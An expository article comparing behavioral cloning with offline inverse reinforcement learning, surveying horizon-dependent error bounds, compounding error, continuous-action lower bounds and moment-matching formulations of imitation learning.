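# Behavioral cloning versus offline inverse reinforcement learning without environment interaction

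## Imitation without rollouts: the two approaches and the data they may use

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, uses records of an expert's sequential decisions to learn to make such decisions itself. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used highway driving as their example. A driver trades following distance against speed, lane preference and many other things, and Abbeel and Ng, though competent drivers, doubted that they could express those trade-offs as numbers.

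The two main approaches are behavioral cloning (BC) and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). BC copies the expert directly, using supervised learning to fit a function from each recorded situation to the action the expert took in it. IRL first infers a reward, a numerical score for each decision under which the expert's behavior would make sense, and then searches for behavior that earns a high total. The first step is the inverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward that a designer supplies and searches for behavior by trial and error.

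Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods run the learner's current policy in the environment to see where it ends up, producing trajectories called rollouts. This is sometimes unacceptable. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, works on tutoring software and clinical care, where students and patients would bear the trial and error. In the setting defined by *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* (Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar, 2020), the learner has recorded behavior but no reward signal, no knowledge of how the environment responds to actions, and no further contact with it. Behavioral cloning (BC) works in this setting unchanged, but IRL has to be adapted. The adapted methods, called offline IRL, infer a reward (or a value function that implies one) from fixed data and derive a policy from it. They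 take more work than BC, so it is important to know when they produce a better policy.

### The decision problem

An episode consists of H decisions, where H is called the horizon. At each step the learner observes a state s and picks an action a. The environment then gives a reward r(s, a), here between 0 and 1, and draws the next state from a transition distribution that depends only on s and a. This setup is a Markov decision process. A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions, and its expected return J(π) is its expected total reward over an episode. Some papers instead use infinite episodes and multiply a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. In that setting, 1/(1−γ) roughly corresponds to H.

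An expert follows a policy πᴱ, and the learner receives its trajectories of states and actions without the rewards. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows the expert to be any policy, optimal or not. The learner outputs a policy πᴸ, which is evaluated by the imitation gap, J(πᴱ) − J(πᴸ), under the true reward that the learner never sees.

The value function Q(s, a) of a policy is the expected return from taking a in s and following the policy afterward, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy would take in s. They satisfy the Bellman equation, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state and γ = 1 if there is no discounting. The occupancy of a policy is the distribution of state-action pairs it visits. Two policies with the same occupancy earn the same return under every reward, so many imitation methods try to match the expert's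 occupancy. But a learner cannot choose an occupancy freely. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) states the constraint as a flow condition: the weight on a state must equal the weight arriving from earlier state-action pairs plus the weight of episodes that start there. The transitions determine how much weight arrives, so a learner that does not know them cannot compute its own occupancy.

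### Behavioral cloning as maximum likelihood

BC chooses, from a class of candidate policies, the one that maximizes the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded state-action pairs. If the expert is deterministic, a cruder version minimizes the number of recorded states in which the candidate disagrees with the expert. Both versions need only the state-action pairs, and if the policy depends only on the current state, the order of the pairs in the dataset doesn't affect the result.

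This indifference to order is also the standard criticism of BC. In Jarrett and colleagues' formulation, the ideal learner would minimize its average mismatch with the expert over the states the learner itself will visit. BC averages over the expert's states instead, because those are the ones in the data. This substitution does no harm if the learner copies the expert perfectly. An imperfect learner drifts into states where its accuracy was never measured, and the next section examines how much this hurts performance as H grows. Most guarantees for BC also rely on realizability, here the assumption that the class of candidate policies contains the expert's.

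### The inverse reinforcement learning loop

Abbeel and Ng suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as whether the car has just hit another one or is driving in the middle lane. The weights are unknown. Each policy has a vector of feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that it accumulates on average, and its return is the weights multiplied into that vector. Their algorithm runs as follows:

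1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Guess a reward: choose the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the guessed reward.
5. Estimate the feature expectations of this new policy.
6. Return to step 2.

When the loop stops, a mixture of the policies it has found performs within ε of the expert under any reward in the class, including the true one. This guarantee comes from matching feature expectations, so it holds even if the guessed weights are wrong. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the expert's reward.

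Without rollouts, step 5 fails because it compares an average over the expert's recorded trajectories, which the learner has, with an average over trajectories of a policy that has never run. Step 1 fails for the same reason, and so does step 4 in practice, since reinforcement learning ordinarily improves a policy by trying it. Abbeel and Ng avoided this problem by assuming access to everything about the decision process except its reward. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, a 2026 thesis, notes that IRL, unlike BC, assumes that the agent can interact online for the final reinforcement learning step, once it has a reward. Without that interaction, even a learner that had inferred the reward exactly would lack a way to act on it.

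### What takes the place of the rollouts

One option is to keep the inverse reinforcement learning loop and use recorded data to estimate the quantities that rollouts would have provided. Off-policy evaluation does this by estimating how well a new policy would perform from trajectories generated by a different policy. Jarrett and colleagues regard this as a hard problem in its own right, and the loop would have to solve it at every iteration. Another option is to fit a model of the transitions and run the rollouts in that model, but they considered this feasible from demonstrations alone only for very small or discrete state spaces. Demonstrations don't show what happens after actions the expert never takes, such as driving through a red light.

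A different line of work drops the loop and learns a value function directly. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, read the Bellman equation backwards:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (expected V of the next state).

For a fixed policy, Q functions and rewards correspond one to one. The version used here is "soft", meaning that V includes a bonus for keeping the policy random. Given Q, the best policy also has a closed form, in which the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its Q. The search over rewards, with a full reinforcement learning run inside it, therefore reduces to a search over Q.

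Writing the guessed reward as Q minus the discounted next value also removes the need for rollouts. IRL has to compare the average guessed reward along the expert's trajectories with the average along the learner's. When the rewritten reward is added up along one of the learner's trajectories, each step's subtracted next value cancels, on average, against the value of the step that follows. Only the value of the starting state remains, and the demonstrations contain starting states.

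IQ-Learn extracts less from the data than it may seem to. Moulin and colleagues point out that without the randomness bonus and the penalty on the reward, the flow condition turns the IQ-Learn objective into an average, over the expert's state-action pairs, of Q at the expert's action minus Q at the learner's action. No next state appears in that expression, so information about the dynamics can enter only through restrictions on which Q functions the method may consider. The formula for recovering the reward does need the next state, but the demonstrations supply one only for actions the expert took. Even for those actions, many different rewards can explain the same behavior, an ambiguity covered in a later section.

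### Demonstrations only, supplementary data, known transitions

Papers on "offline" imitation cover at least three different situations, and a result from one of them often fails to carry over.

A learner given only expert demonstrations knows what the expert did and what followed, but has no evidence about the consequences of any other action. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) calls this the no-interaction setting.

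Other work adds supplementary data, meaning recorded transitions from policies other than the expert's, still without reward labels. A hospital might have a few cases handled by a leading specialist and thousands handled by everyone else. *TROFI* (2025) lists several methods that learn from reward-free datasets. Offline Reinforced Imitation Learning (ORIL) first learns a reward with an adversarial loss, which trains a classifier to distinguish expert behavior from other behavior, and then trains a policy on that reward. Optimal Transport Reward (OTR) also produces a reward before training a policy. Discriminator-Weighted Behavioral Cloning (DWBC) is closer to BC and adds the output of such a classifier to the BC objective. If a reward-learning method uses the extra data and beats a BC baseline trained only on the demonstrations, the data may explain the difference, and a BC variant such as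 DWBC might also have beaten that baseline with the same data.

In the known-transitions setting, the learner knows exactly how states follow from actions and lacks only the reward. It is not allowed to interact with the real environment, or does not need to, because it can simulate any number of rollouts. The loop of Abbeel and Ng therefore runs as written, and the comparison table in Moulin and colleagues marks that algorithm as requiring known transitions. Text generation also belongs in this setting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a language model's state as the text so far and its action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), so the next state is the old text with the token appended. The success of IRL on language models is therefore weak evidence that it will work for a robot or a patient whose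 responses nobody can simulate.

These situations are easy to confuse because papers use the terms differently. Sun and van der Schaar define offline IRL as we do here, by unknown dynamics and no interaction, but their table of solvers lists BC under that heading, alongside a method that Jarrett and colleagues designed to avoid learning an intermediate reward. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) reserves "inverse RL" for learners that can interact with the environment or know its dynamics, and uses "value-based" for any method that derives a policy from a learned value or reward. It also studies interactive imitation, in which the learner does its own rollouts and queries the expert for what it would have done in the states the learner reaches. This setting is outside the offline problem but useful for comparison.

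### The performance difference lemma

Nearly every theoretical argument about these methods starts from the same identity, which expresses the imitation gap as a sum of step-by-step differences between actions. Moulin and colleagues trace it to Kakade and Langford (2002) and Howard (1960). The identity has two versions, and *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) bases its classification of imitation algorithms partly on the difference between them.

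Imagine a policy that acts as the expert for the first t steps and as the learner for the rest. At t = 0 it is the learner, and at t = H it is the expert. Raising t by one changes a single decision: in a state that the expert has reached, the expert's action replaces the learner's, and the learner takes over afterwards. The change in return is a difference in the learner's value function, Qᴸ. Adding up all H changes gives the expert-state form:

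The gap in expected return between the expert and the learner, J(πᴱ) − J(πᴸ), equals the sum over t of the average of [Qᴸ(s, expert's action) − Qᴸ(s, learner's action)], with s drawn from the states **the expert** visits at step t.

Now let the learner go first and the expert finish. The same bookkeeping gives the learner-state form:

The gap in expected return between the expert and the learner, J(πᴱ) − J(πᴸ), equals the sum over time steps t of the average of [Qᴱ(s, expert's action) − Qᴱ(s, learner's action)], where s is drawn from the states the learner visits at step t.

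Both forms are exact, but they require different knowledge to use. In the expert-state form, the states are recorded, but Qᴸ is unknown because it depends on the hidden reward, the transitions and the learner's later actions. Swamy and colleagues handle this by taking the worst case over a class of functions rich enough to contain Qᴸ. These functions can take values as large as the horizon, because one action may determine the whole remaining return. The learner-state form uses Qᴱ instead, which often varies much less between actions. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with little loss of return, then no action makes much difference to Qᴱ. A bound on that difference, usually written μ, is called recoverability.

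*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) expresses the two forms as inequalities. The gap is at most H times the expected number of disagreements between learner and expert along the expert's trajectories, and at most μ times the expected number along the learner's trajectories. When μ is 1 and H is 1,000, the second inequality is far more attractive, but an offline learner cannot minimize the number of disagreements in it. Doing so requires rollouts to find out which states the learner visits and an expert on call to label them. Fixed demonstrations can support only the expert-state form, with its factor of H.

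### A cliff

How much that factor matters depends on the consequences of a mistake. In the cliff task, which Swamy and colleagues call a piece of folklore, the expert walks along an edge and, in the version used here, earns a reward of 1 per step. A wrong action sends the walker over the edge, and it earns nothing for that step or any later one. Suppose a BC learner errs with probability 0.001 at each step while it is still on the path.

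A fall at the first step loses all H rewards, a fall at the second loses H − 1, and so on. Rajaraman and colleagues give the expected loss from such mistakes as Hε + (H−1)ε(1−ε) + … + ε(1−ε)ᴴ⁻¹, where ε is the mistake rate. With ε = 0.001, the loss is about 4.9 of the 100 available rewards over 100 steps, and about 18.8 of 200 over 200 steps. Doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss, an effect called compounding error. If the cliff were level ground, so that a wrong action lost only one step's reward and the learner could continue, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

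Both forms of the lemma give the 4.9, but they calculate it differently. In the learner-state form, a mistake at the first of 100 steps costs 100, the amount the expert would have earned from there. Steps after a fall contribute nothing, because every action there is worth zero even to the expert. In the expert-state form, there are no falls, so all 100 steps contribute. A mistake at the first step costs only 95.2, the total the learner could expect if it took the correct action at that step and then made errors at its usual rate. On level ground, a mistake costs exactly 1 in either form.

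The BC learner's error rate on the expert's states is 0.1 percent in both the cliff task and the level-ground task. The demonstrations can also be identical, because the expert never errs and so never shows what follows an error. If they are identical, any method that has only those demonstrations, whether it fits actions or infers a reward, must return the same policy for both tasks. To distinguish the tasks, it would need to know the transitions or have a recording of another agent falling.

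## How the error of behavioral cloning grows with the horizon

In the cliff task, doubling the horizon nearly quadrupled the loss, but that calculation held the learner's error rate fixed at 0.1 percent per step. A real learner's error rate depends on its demonstrations, which are longer when episodes are longer. The loss of BC therefore depends on the horizon H in two ways, through the effect of errors over an episode and through the error rate itself. The classical analysis treats these effects separately and finds that the loss grows as H².

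### The classical bound in two steps

The argument goes back to Ross and Bagnell (2010). Foster and colleagues restate it for a deterministic expert and a finite class Π of candidate policies that includes the expert. They write |Π| for the number of candidates and n for the number of recorded trajectories.

The first step is ordinary supervised learning. BC picks a candidate that agrees with the expert on every recorded decision. With probability at least 1 − δ, this candidate's error rate on fresh expert trajectories, averaged over the H steps, is at most about log(|Π|/δ)/n. The bound depends on the number of trajectories n rather than the number of decisions nH because decisions within a trajectory depend on each other, so a longer trajectory may not contain more information. For example, if a driver takes either the coast road or the mountain road and stays on it, 500 recorded steps on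 the coast road don't show how to drive in the mountains.

The second step converts the error rate into lost return. Let R be the largest total reward an episode can pay. An average error rate of ε means Hε expected disagreements per expert trajectory, and by the expert-state form of the performance difference lemma each one costs at most R. The imitation gap is therefore at most RHε. Putting the two steps together gives

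imitation gap ≲ RH · log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where ≲ hides a constant. If every step can pay up to 1, then R = H and the bound grows as H². Keeping the gap below a fixed number of reward units would then take a number of demonstrations proportional to H².

Neither step can be improved by itself. According to Foster and colleagues, the first is tight even if Π contains only two policies, and Ross and Bagnell constructed a three-state problem in which the second is tight. But the two steps need not be tight on the same problems, so their product can still be too pessimistic. For example, Rajaraman and colleagues noticed that BC makes no mistakes on Ross and Bagnell's problem once it has seen a single demonstration, so it would not have the error rate ε that the example assumes.

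### A lower bound for every learner

Rajaraman and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could avoid the quadratic growth. They studied the tabular case, with a finite number |S| of states and an expert that may act differently in the same state at different time steps. BC then fills in a table of states and time steps, copying the recorded action where there is one and choosing an arbitrary action elsewhere.

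For a deterministic expert, such a learner can only err at state-time pairs that do not appear in the demonstrations. Suppose the expert visits some state at step t with probability p. All n trajectories miss it with probability (1−p)ⁿ, so it adds at most p(1−p)ⁿ to the expected error rate at that step, and this bound is below 1/n for every p. Summing over states gives an error rate of at most |S|/n, and the second classical step turns that into a gap of order |S|H²/n.

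Their lower bound has the same form. For any learner, there is a decision problem and a deterministic expert for which the expected gap is at least a constant times the smaller of H and |S|H²/n. At a state absent from the data, the learner has no information about what the expert would do or where any action leads. They built the problem so that a wrong guess at such a state reduces the learner's reward for the rest of the episode.

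This bound applies to both offline IRL and BC. An IRL method has the same demonstrations, so whatever reward it infers, it still has to guess how to act in states of this problem that the demonstrations don't include. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the bound holds even for a learner that can interact with the environment for n episodes. In their analysis, only knowledge of the transitions improves the rate (covered in a later section). Without that knowledge, BC is optimal up to a constant in the tabular setting.

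### Counting bad trajectories instead of bad steps

Foster and colleagues showed that the tabular result doesn't settle the matter in favor of H², because a table with separate entries for every time step is an unusually large policy class. Their analysis covers general policy classes and starts from the maximum-likelihood version of BC, which minimizes the log loss (the negative of the log-likelihood).

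The probability of a whole trajectory under a policy π is the product of the probabilities π assigns to the actions and the probabilities with which the environment produces the states. The environment's probabilities do not depend on π, so minimizing the log loss over single decisions also maximizes the likelihood of the recorded trajectories. BC therefore performs maximum likelihood estimation of the expert's distribution over trajectories, even though it never learns the transitions.

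Statisticians have long known how quickly such estimates converge. The natural measure is the squared Hellinger distance, which for two distributions P and Q over trajectories τ is

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))², summed over all τ.

The squared distance D² between the learner's and the expert's trajectory distributions is 0 if the distributions agree and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. With probability at least 1 − δ, D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, a bound in which the horizon does not appear.

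The remaining step is to convert this distance into lost return without introducing a factor of H. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues do this using the probability ρ that learner and expert disagree at least once during an episode. One can measure ρ by letting the expert act and checking at each state what the learner would have done, or by letting the learner act and checking what the expert would have done. Both methods give the same ρ, because an episode without any disagreement has the same probability whoever is acting. The number of disagreements could differ greatly between the two, because after a first mistake the learner may visit states the expert never sees.

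An episode with no disagreement costs nothing and any other episode costs at most R, so the gap is at most Rρ. They also show that ρ ≤ 4D². The result is

imitation gap ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

This bound is smaller than the classical one by a factor of H. In the classical argument, each disagreement with the expert adds a loss of up to R, even though an entire episode can lose at most R. A learner that takes the wrong road at step 1 and then disagrees with the expert for 500 steps is therefore assigned a loss of up to 500R.

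Mistakes can also be scattered, as on the cliff, where each one happens independently of the others. The first classical step then overestimates the error, because scattered mistakes show up quickly in the data. Suppose a candidate policy departs from the expert on 0.1 percent of steps, independently across steps. Its chance of agreeing with all 50 demonstrations of 100 steps each is about 0.7 percent. With 200 steps per demonstration, the chance drops to about 0.005 percent. A longer horizon increases the reward lost to each mistake, but it also rules out more of the candidates that make mistakes, so one factor of H cancels.

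Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, found the same pattern in a different problem, where the transitions change between recording and deployment and the learner may stop early. When they treated each step separately, their requirement grew as H², even with a fixed upper bound on total cost. Certifying whole stretches of a trajectory removed that growth.

Log loss isn't strictly necessary for the improvement. Foster and colleagues prove that counting disagreements gives the same rate if all candidate policies are deterministic and the learner fits the data exactly. They argue that log loss is more robust when training stops short of the optimum, because an excess of ε in the disagreement loss can reduce the return by RHε, compared with Rε for log loss. Much of that difference arises because they average the first loss over time steps and sum the second over the trajectory.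 Log loss has the more practical advantage that it also works for stochastic experts.

### What the four rates mean

The new bound still depends on H through R and |Π|. If a policy has separate parameters for each step, log |Π| is a sum of H terms, but |Π| need not grow with H if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a single neural network does. Foster and colleagues therefore distinguish four cases for deterministic experts. The table omits constants and uses |Π₁| for the number of candidates for a single time step.

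| Reward | Parameters shared across steps | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: total at most R, whatever the horizon | R log\|Π\| / n | HR log\|Π₁\| / n |
| Dense: up to 1 per step, so R = H | H log\|Π\| / n | H² log\|Π₁\| / n |

The tabular lower bound belongs in the bottom right cell. One factor of H comes from the reward scale and the other from learning H separate policies. Nearly all applied work shares parameters, so it belongs in the left column.

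Suppose a problem has 100 states, 4 actions, a dense reward and δ = 0.05, and we want a gap of at most 10 percent of the maximum return H. There are 4¹⁰⁰ policies that ignore the time step, so log |Π| is about 139, and the explicit bound above gives roughly 11,400 demonstrations, whether an episode has 100 steps or 200. With a separate policy for each step, the number rises to about 1.1 million at H = 100 and 2.2 million at H = 200. These are worst-case guarantees, and a typical problem would need far fewer demonstrations, so how the numbers change with H and the policy class is more informative than the totals.

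In the bottom left cell, the gap grows linearly with H in reward units, but so does the available reward. The guaranteed loss therefore stays constant as a share of what the expert could earn.

### Interaction does not beat the linear rate

Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order as the H/n rate. The construction uses only two states, two actions, two candidate policies and two candidate reward functions. In it, the expert can recover from any mistake while losing one unit of reward (recoverability μ = 1). The bound also applies to interactive learners and to learners that know the transitions.

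A simple example shows how the error can grow linearly with the horizon H. With probability 1/n, an episode starts in a rare state and stays there; otherwise it starts in a common state where both candidate policies agree. In the rare state, one action earns 1 per step and the other earns nothing, and the expert always takes the rewarded action. About 37 percent of datasets with n trajectories never contain the rare state. A learner with such a dataset has to guess which action to take there, and a wrong guess loses all H rewards whenever an episode starts in that state. The expected gap between the learner and the expert is about 0.18 H/n. Letting the learner act for n episodes doesn't help, because it cannot choose where an episode starts. Inferring a reward doesn't help either, because the dataset lacks the demonstrations that would distinguish the two possible reward functions.

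Interaction does help in some cases. With separate parameters for each step, Foster and colleagues show that an interactive learner can replace the factor R by μ, which is much smaller if mistakes can be corrected with little loss of reward. The H² lower bound still holds for interactive learners only because it uses a problem where correcting mistakes loses a lot of reward. They also construct an example with an extra state that reveals which of two experts the learner is facing. The expert never goes there, so no demonstration includes it, but a learner that explores can visit it and identify the expert almost at once. They acknowledge that both the construction and the resulting advantage are artificial, but the example shows that rollouts can provide information missing from recorded expert behavior.

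### Experts who act at random

For a stochastic expert, agreement on every action is no longer possible even for a perfect copy, so the argument through ρ breaks down. Foster and colleagues replace it with a bound that depends on how much the expert's own randomness affects its return. At each step, take the difference between the value of the action the expert happened to choose and the average value of its actions in that state. Square it, average over the expert's trajectories and add up the steps. Calling the total σ², they obtain

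imitation gap ≲ √(σ² log(|Π|/δ) / n) + R log(n) · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

If the expert is deterministic, σ² = 0 and the bound matches the earlier result up to a factor of log n. Since σ² is at most R², the bound remains independent of H under sparse reward. Under dense reward, σ can be as large as H, and the gap is then of order H√(log|Π|/n). Keeping that gap below a fixed number of reward units takes on the order of H² demonstrations, so the earlier quadratic requirement applies again even with shared parameters.

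The slower 1/√n rate comes from the difficulty of estimating the expert's action probabilities. Suppose the expert's first choice decides whether the episode earns H or nothing, and the expert picks the good option 60 percent of the time. From 100 demonstrations, a learner estimates that frequency with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If it estimates 55 percent and acts accordingly, its expected return is 5 percent of H lower than the expert's.

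It could just as easily have settled on 65 percent and outperformed the expert. In this example, the errors cancel when averaged over datasets. This cancellation explains an apparent conflict in the literature. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a bound of order |S|H² log(n)/n for stochastic experts in the tabular case, which shrinks much faster than 1/√n. But their bound is on the expected gap, and Foster and colleagues argue that it relies on an unbiased estimate of the expert's policy, which is available only in small finite problems. They prove that the 1/√n rate is unavoidable for any single dataset. For every learner, offline or interactive, there is an expert with variance at most σ² such that the gap is at least a constant times √(σ²/n) with probability at least 1/8. The construction uses three states and two policies.

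If no single action raises or lowers the expert's expected return by more than a small amount μ̃, then σ² is at most μ̃²H, and the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed gap grows linearly in H instead of quadratically. μ̃ is presumably small for many human experts who vary their behavior in harmless ways.

### Two simulated tests

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction of horizon independence on two tasks whose length they could change without changing their difficulty. One was Walker2d, a physics simulation in which a two-legged figure must walk to the right. The policy takes 17 numbers describing the body as input and outputs 6 continuous joint commands. The other was BeamRider, an Atari shooting game in which the state is the screen image and there are 9 actions.

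Both experts were neural networks trained beforehand with reinforcement learning. The Walker2d expert always took the mean of its action distribution, and the BeamRider expert always took its most probable action, so both were deterministic. The imitator had the same architecture as the expert, started from new random weights, and trained on the log loss. The experimenters varied the horizon H from 50 to 500 and rescaled rewards so that the expert averaged 1 at every H. This setup corresponds to the top left cell of the table.

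In Walker2d, the imitation gap was largely independent of the horizon H. In BeamRider, it shrank somewhat as H increased. Foster and colleagues conjecture that it shrank because longer episodes contain more data, with n demonstrations supplying nH decisions. In a third task, where a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets correctly, the gap increased with H. Longer sequences in this task require a more complicated expert, and the size of the expert network's weights increased accordingly.

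These tests support the theory under favorable conditions. The imitator had the same architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy, which would not be guaranteed with a human demonstrator. The tests did not include an inverse method, so they do not show whether one would have done better. The Walker2d result is also stronger than the theory would suggest, because Walker2d has continuous actions.

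### Continuous actions

All the bounds so far treat an action as either right or wrong, but a learner choosing a continuous action, such as a steering angle, can come very close to the expert's choice and will almost never match it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows how much the earlier arguments depend on exact matches. Suppose the expert's action is a function of one number between 0 and 1, with slope at most 1, and the learner sees n exact samples. The learner can learn the function to within an average error of about 1/n, yet the expected share of its actions that fail to match the expert's exactly is still 100 percent. The Hellinger distance has the same defect when the expert is deterministic. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can compound.

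The alternative is to measure how far the learner's action is from the expert's. If the learner's value function changes by at most L when the action changes by one unit, the gap is at most L times the total distance between the actions along the expert's trajectories. This bound is proportional to L, which can be exponentially large in H.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this happens even in systems that look harmless. The next state is a smooth, deterministic function of the current state and action, a function the learner does not know. The expert's policy is also smooth and deterministic. The system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small disturbance dies out exponentially fast, both when the expert is in control (closed-loop stability) and when a fixed sequence of actions runs without feedback (open-loop stability).

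Their main theorem shows that some learner can reduce its error on the expert's own states to order ε. But for any learner that outputs a "simple" policy, there is a system in the family where its expected extra cost is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ · ε, up to a ceiling that does not depend on H. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. A policy is simple if it depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. Ordinary neural network policies trained with squared error are simple in this sense.

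The theorem restricts the learned policy but not the learning algorithm. Simchowitz and colleagues state that it covers BC, inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction, and offline reinforcement learning. It also applies to a learner that knows the true cost function, because the proof uses the same cost for every system in the family. An inverse method that recovered the reward perfectly but returned a simple policy would therefore still be subject to the bound.

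Errors can compound because the learner is uncertain about the transitions. A one-dimensional system illustrates this. Let x be the learner's deviation from the expert's path and u its correction. The next deviation is either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u, and the learner can't tell which from the demonstrations because the expert never deviates. Near the path, a smooth policy responds roughly in proportion to the deviation, so u ≈ kx. Choosing k = −1.1 cancels the deviation in the first system but multiplies its size by 2.2 at every step in the second. The best compromise, k = 0, still lets the deviation grow by 10 percent per step in either system.

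This toy system is unstable without control, unlike the systems in the theorem. Doing nothing would be safe in those systems, but a learner that did nothing would fail to imitate the actions the expert takes in the demonstrations. If the learner matches those actions with a smooth policy, its behavior in directions the demonstrations don't cover destabilizes at least one of two systems that produce identical demonstrations. A learner that knew the transitions could choose only policies that keep the true system stable.

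### Policies and data that avoid the exponential

This construction fails if any one of the three restrictions on simple policies is dropped. In the one-dimensional example, a policy with memory can compare its deviation before and after a correction, work out the sign and act accordingly. The construction can also fail for policies that switch abruptly between nearby states or whose randomness depends on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues give a weaker lower bound for a broad class of smooth random policies, so more flexible randomness may reduce the problem without removing it.

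They ran several methods on the system from their proof. With an ordinary network and squared error, the cost of BC rollouts rose during training even though the validation loss fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system settles by itself. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than ordinary BC. Adding action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time, improved them further.

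Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks avoid exponential compounding of errors if the system is open-loop stable, with no change to the demonstrations. While a chunk runs, the policy doesn't react to the state, so a badly chosen reaction cannot amplify a deviation, and the deviation dies down because the system is stable. The stability assumption is plausible for many robot arms, where the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them.

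If the system is unstable without feedback, no choice of policy avoids exponential error growth in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows as 2ᴴ · ε until it reaches a constant, so an error of one in a million becomes large after about 20 steps. The bound holds for any policy, including those with memory, as long as the state has at least on the order of log H dimensions. The expert can still control the system, but its demonstrations don't contain enough information for a learner to do the same.

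The remaining remedy is to change the data. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain BC avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out in all directions, the expert stabilizes the system and the training error is small enough. Zhang and colleagues obtain a similar benefit by adding random noise to the expert's actions during some of the recordings. The noise pushes the system slightly off its usual path, so the recording includes the expert's response. In simulated running tasks with a cheetah-like and a humanoid body, BC with enough noise performed as well as methods that repeatedly query the expert, and it was more reliable on the humanoid. But someone has to add the noise during recording, so a learner that is given a finished set of clean demonstrations can't use this method, though it can still use chunking.

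Walker2d showed no sign of exponential error growth, but this doesn't contradict the lower bounds. They concern the worst system in a family designed to prove them, and a given simulator need not resemble that system. The horizon-free theorem doesn't explain the good result either if the imitator only came close to the expert's joint commands. Explaining it would require examining how the walking figure responds to small errors.

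### Room for a reward-based method

Suppose the learner has only expert demonstrations and its policy class contains the expert. With finitely many actions, a deterministic expert and shared parameters, BC already has the best possible dependence on both H and n. Offline IRL cannot improve that rate across all problems, and the two-state lower bound holds even if the learner knows that the reward is one of two candidates. The lower bound leaves the factor log |Π| open because it uses a class of only two policies. If a small class of rewards or value functions could describe an expert whose policy requires a very large class, an inverse method might need fewer demonstrations.

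An inverse method might also do better than BC on particular problems because of how it acts in states missing from the data. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in the tabular case, all deterministic policies that agree with the demonstrations have the same likelihood, so BC has no principled way to choose among them. When BC trains a network, the choice depends on how the network happens to generalize. An inverse method chooses based on its assumptions about the reward, and could choose better if those are right. For example, a driver's demonstrations might suggest a reward for staying in the lane, which would imply steering back after a drift, even if the driver never drifted.

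To use the reward, a learner still has to know which way to steer. In the one-dimensional example, it may be certain that the deviation should be zero but not know whether to correct to the left or to the right. As in the cliff example, clean demonstrations don't show which direction to take. Chunking, memory and noisier demonstrations help in some of these cases, but BC can use them too.

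## What matching rewards or values can guarantee without rollouts

One common argument for inverse reinforcement learning is that its imitation gap grows linearly with the horizon, while that of behavioral cloning grows quadratically. Swamy and colleagues generalize this argument in *Of Moments and Matching* by describing many imitation algorithms as versions of a single game. In their framework, the linear guarantee holds only for versions that require interaction with the environment, which an offline learner doesn't have.

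### A game between a policy and a critic

A moment is the average value of a function of the state and action, such as a car's average speed or the share of time it spends in the left lane. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee extends from weighted sums of features to any class of functions that contains the true reward. A learner that matches the expert's average for every function in the class earns the same return as the expert.

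One player in the game, the learner, chooses a policy, and the other, the critic, chooses a function f. The critic looks for an f with a higher average under the learner's policy than under the expert's, so f acts as a negative reward. If the policy class contains the expert's policy, the learner can reduce the payoff to zero by copying it. In practice, an algorithm stops at a policy against which the critic can still obtain a payoff of ε. Restricting f to values between −½ and ½, so that no two differ by more than 1, keeps the constants simple.

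Swamy and colleagues define three payoffs, each averaged over the H steps of an episode:

- Reward matching: the average of f along the learner's trajectories minus its average along the expert's trajectories.
- Offline Q matching: the average of f(s, learner's action) − f(s, expert's action) over the states s that the expert visits.
- Interactive Q matching: the average of that same difference over the states that the learner visits.

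Reward matching uses the learner's own trajectories, so it needs either rollouts or known transitions to simulate them. Interactive Q matching needs rollouts and an expert available to query. Offline Q matching needs only the demonstrations, because the learner can compute its own action in any recorded state.

Most well-known algorithms fit one of these descriptions. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a classifier to separate learner and expert trajectories and uses its output as a reward, so it belongs to reward matching. DAgger, in which the expert labels the states the learner reaches, belongs to interactive Q matching. Swamy and colleagues place BC under offline Q matching, along with ValueDICE, which a later section covers.

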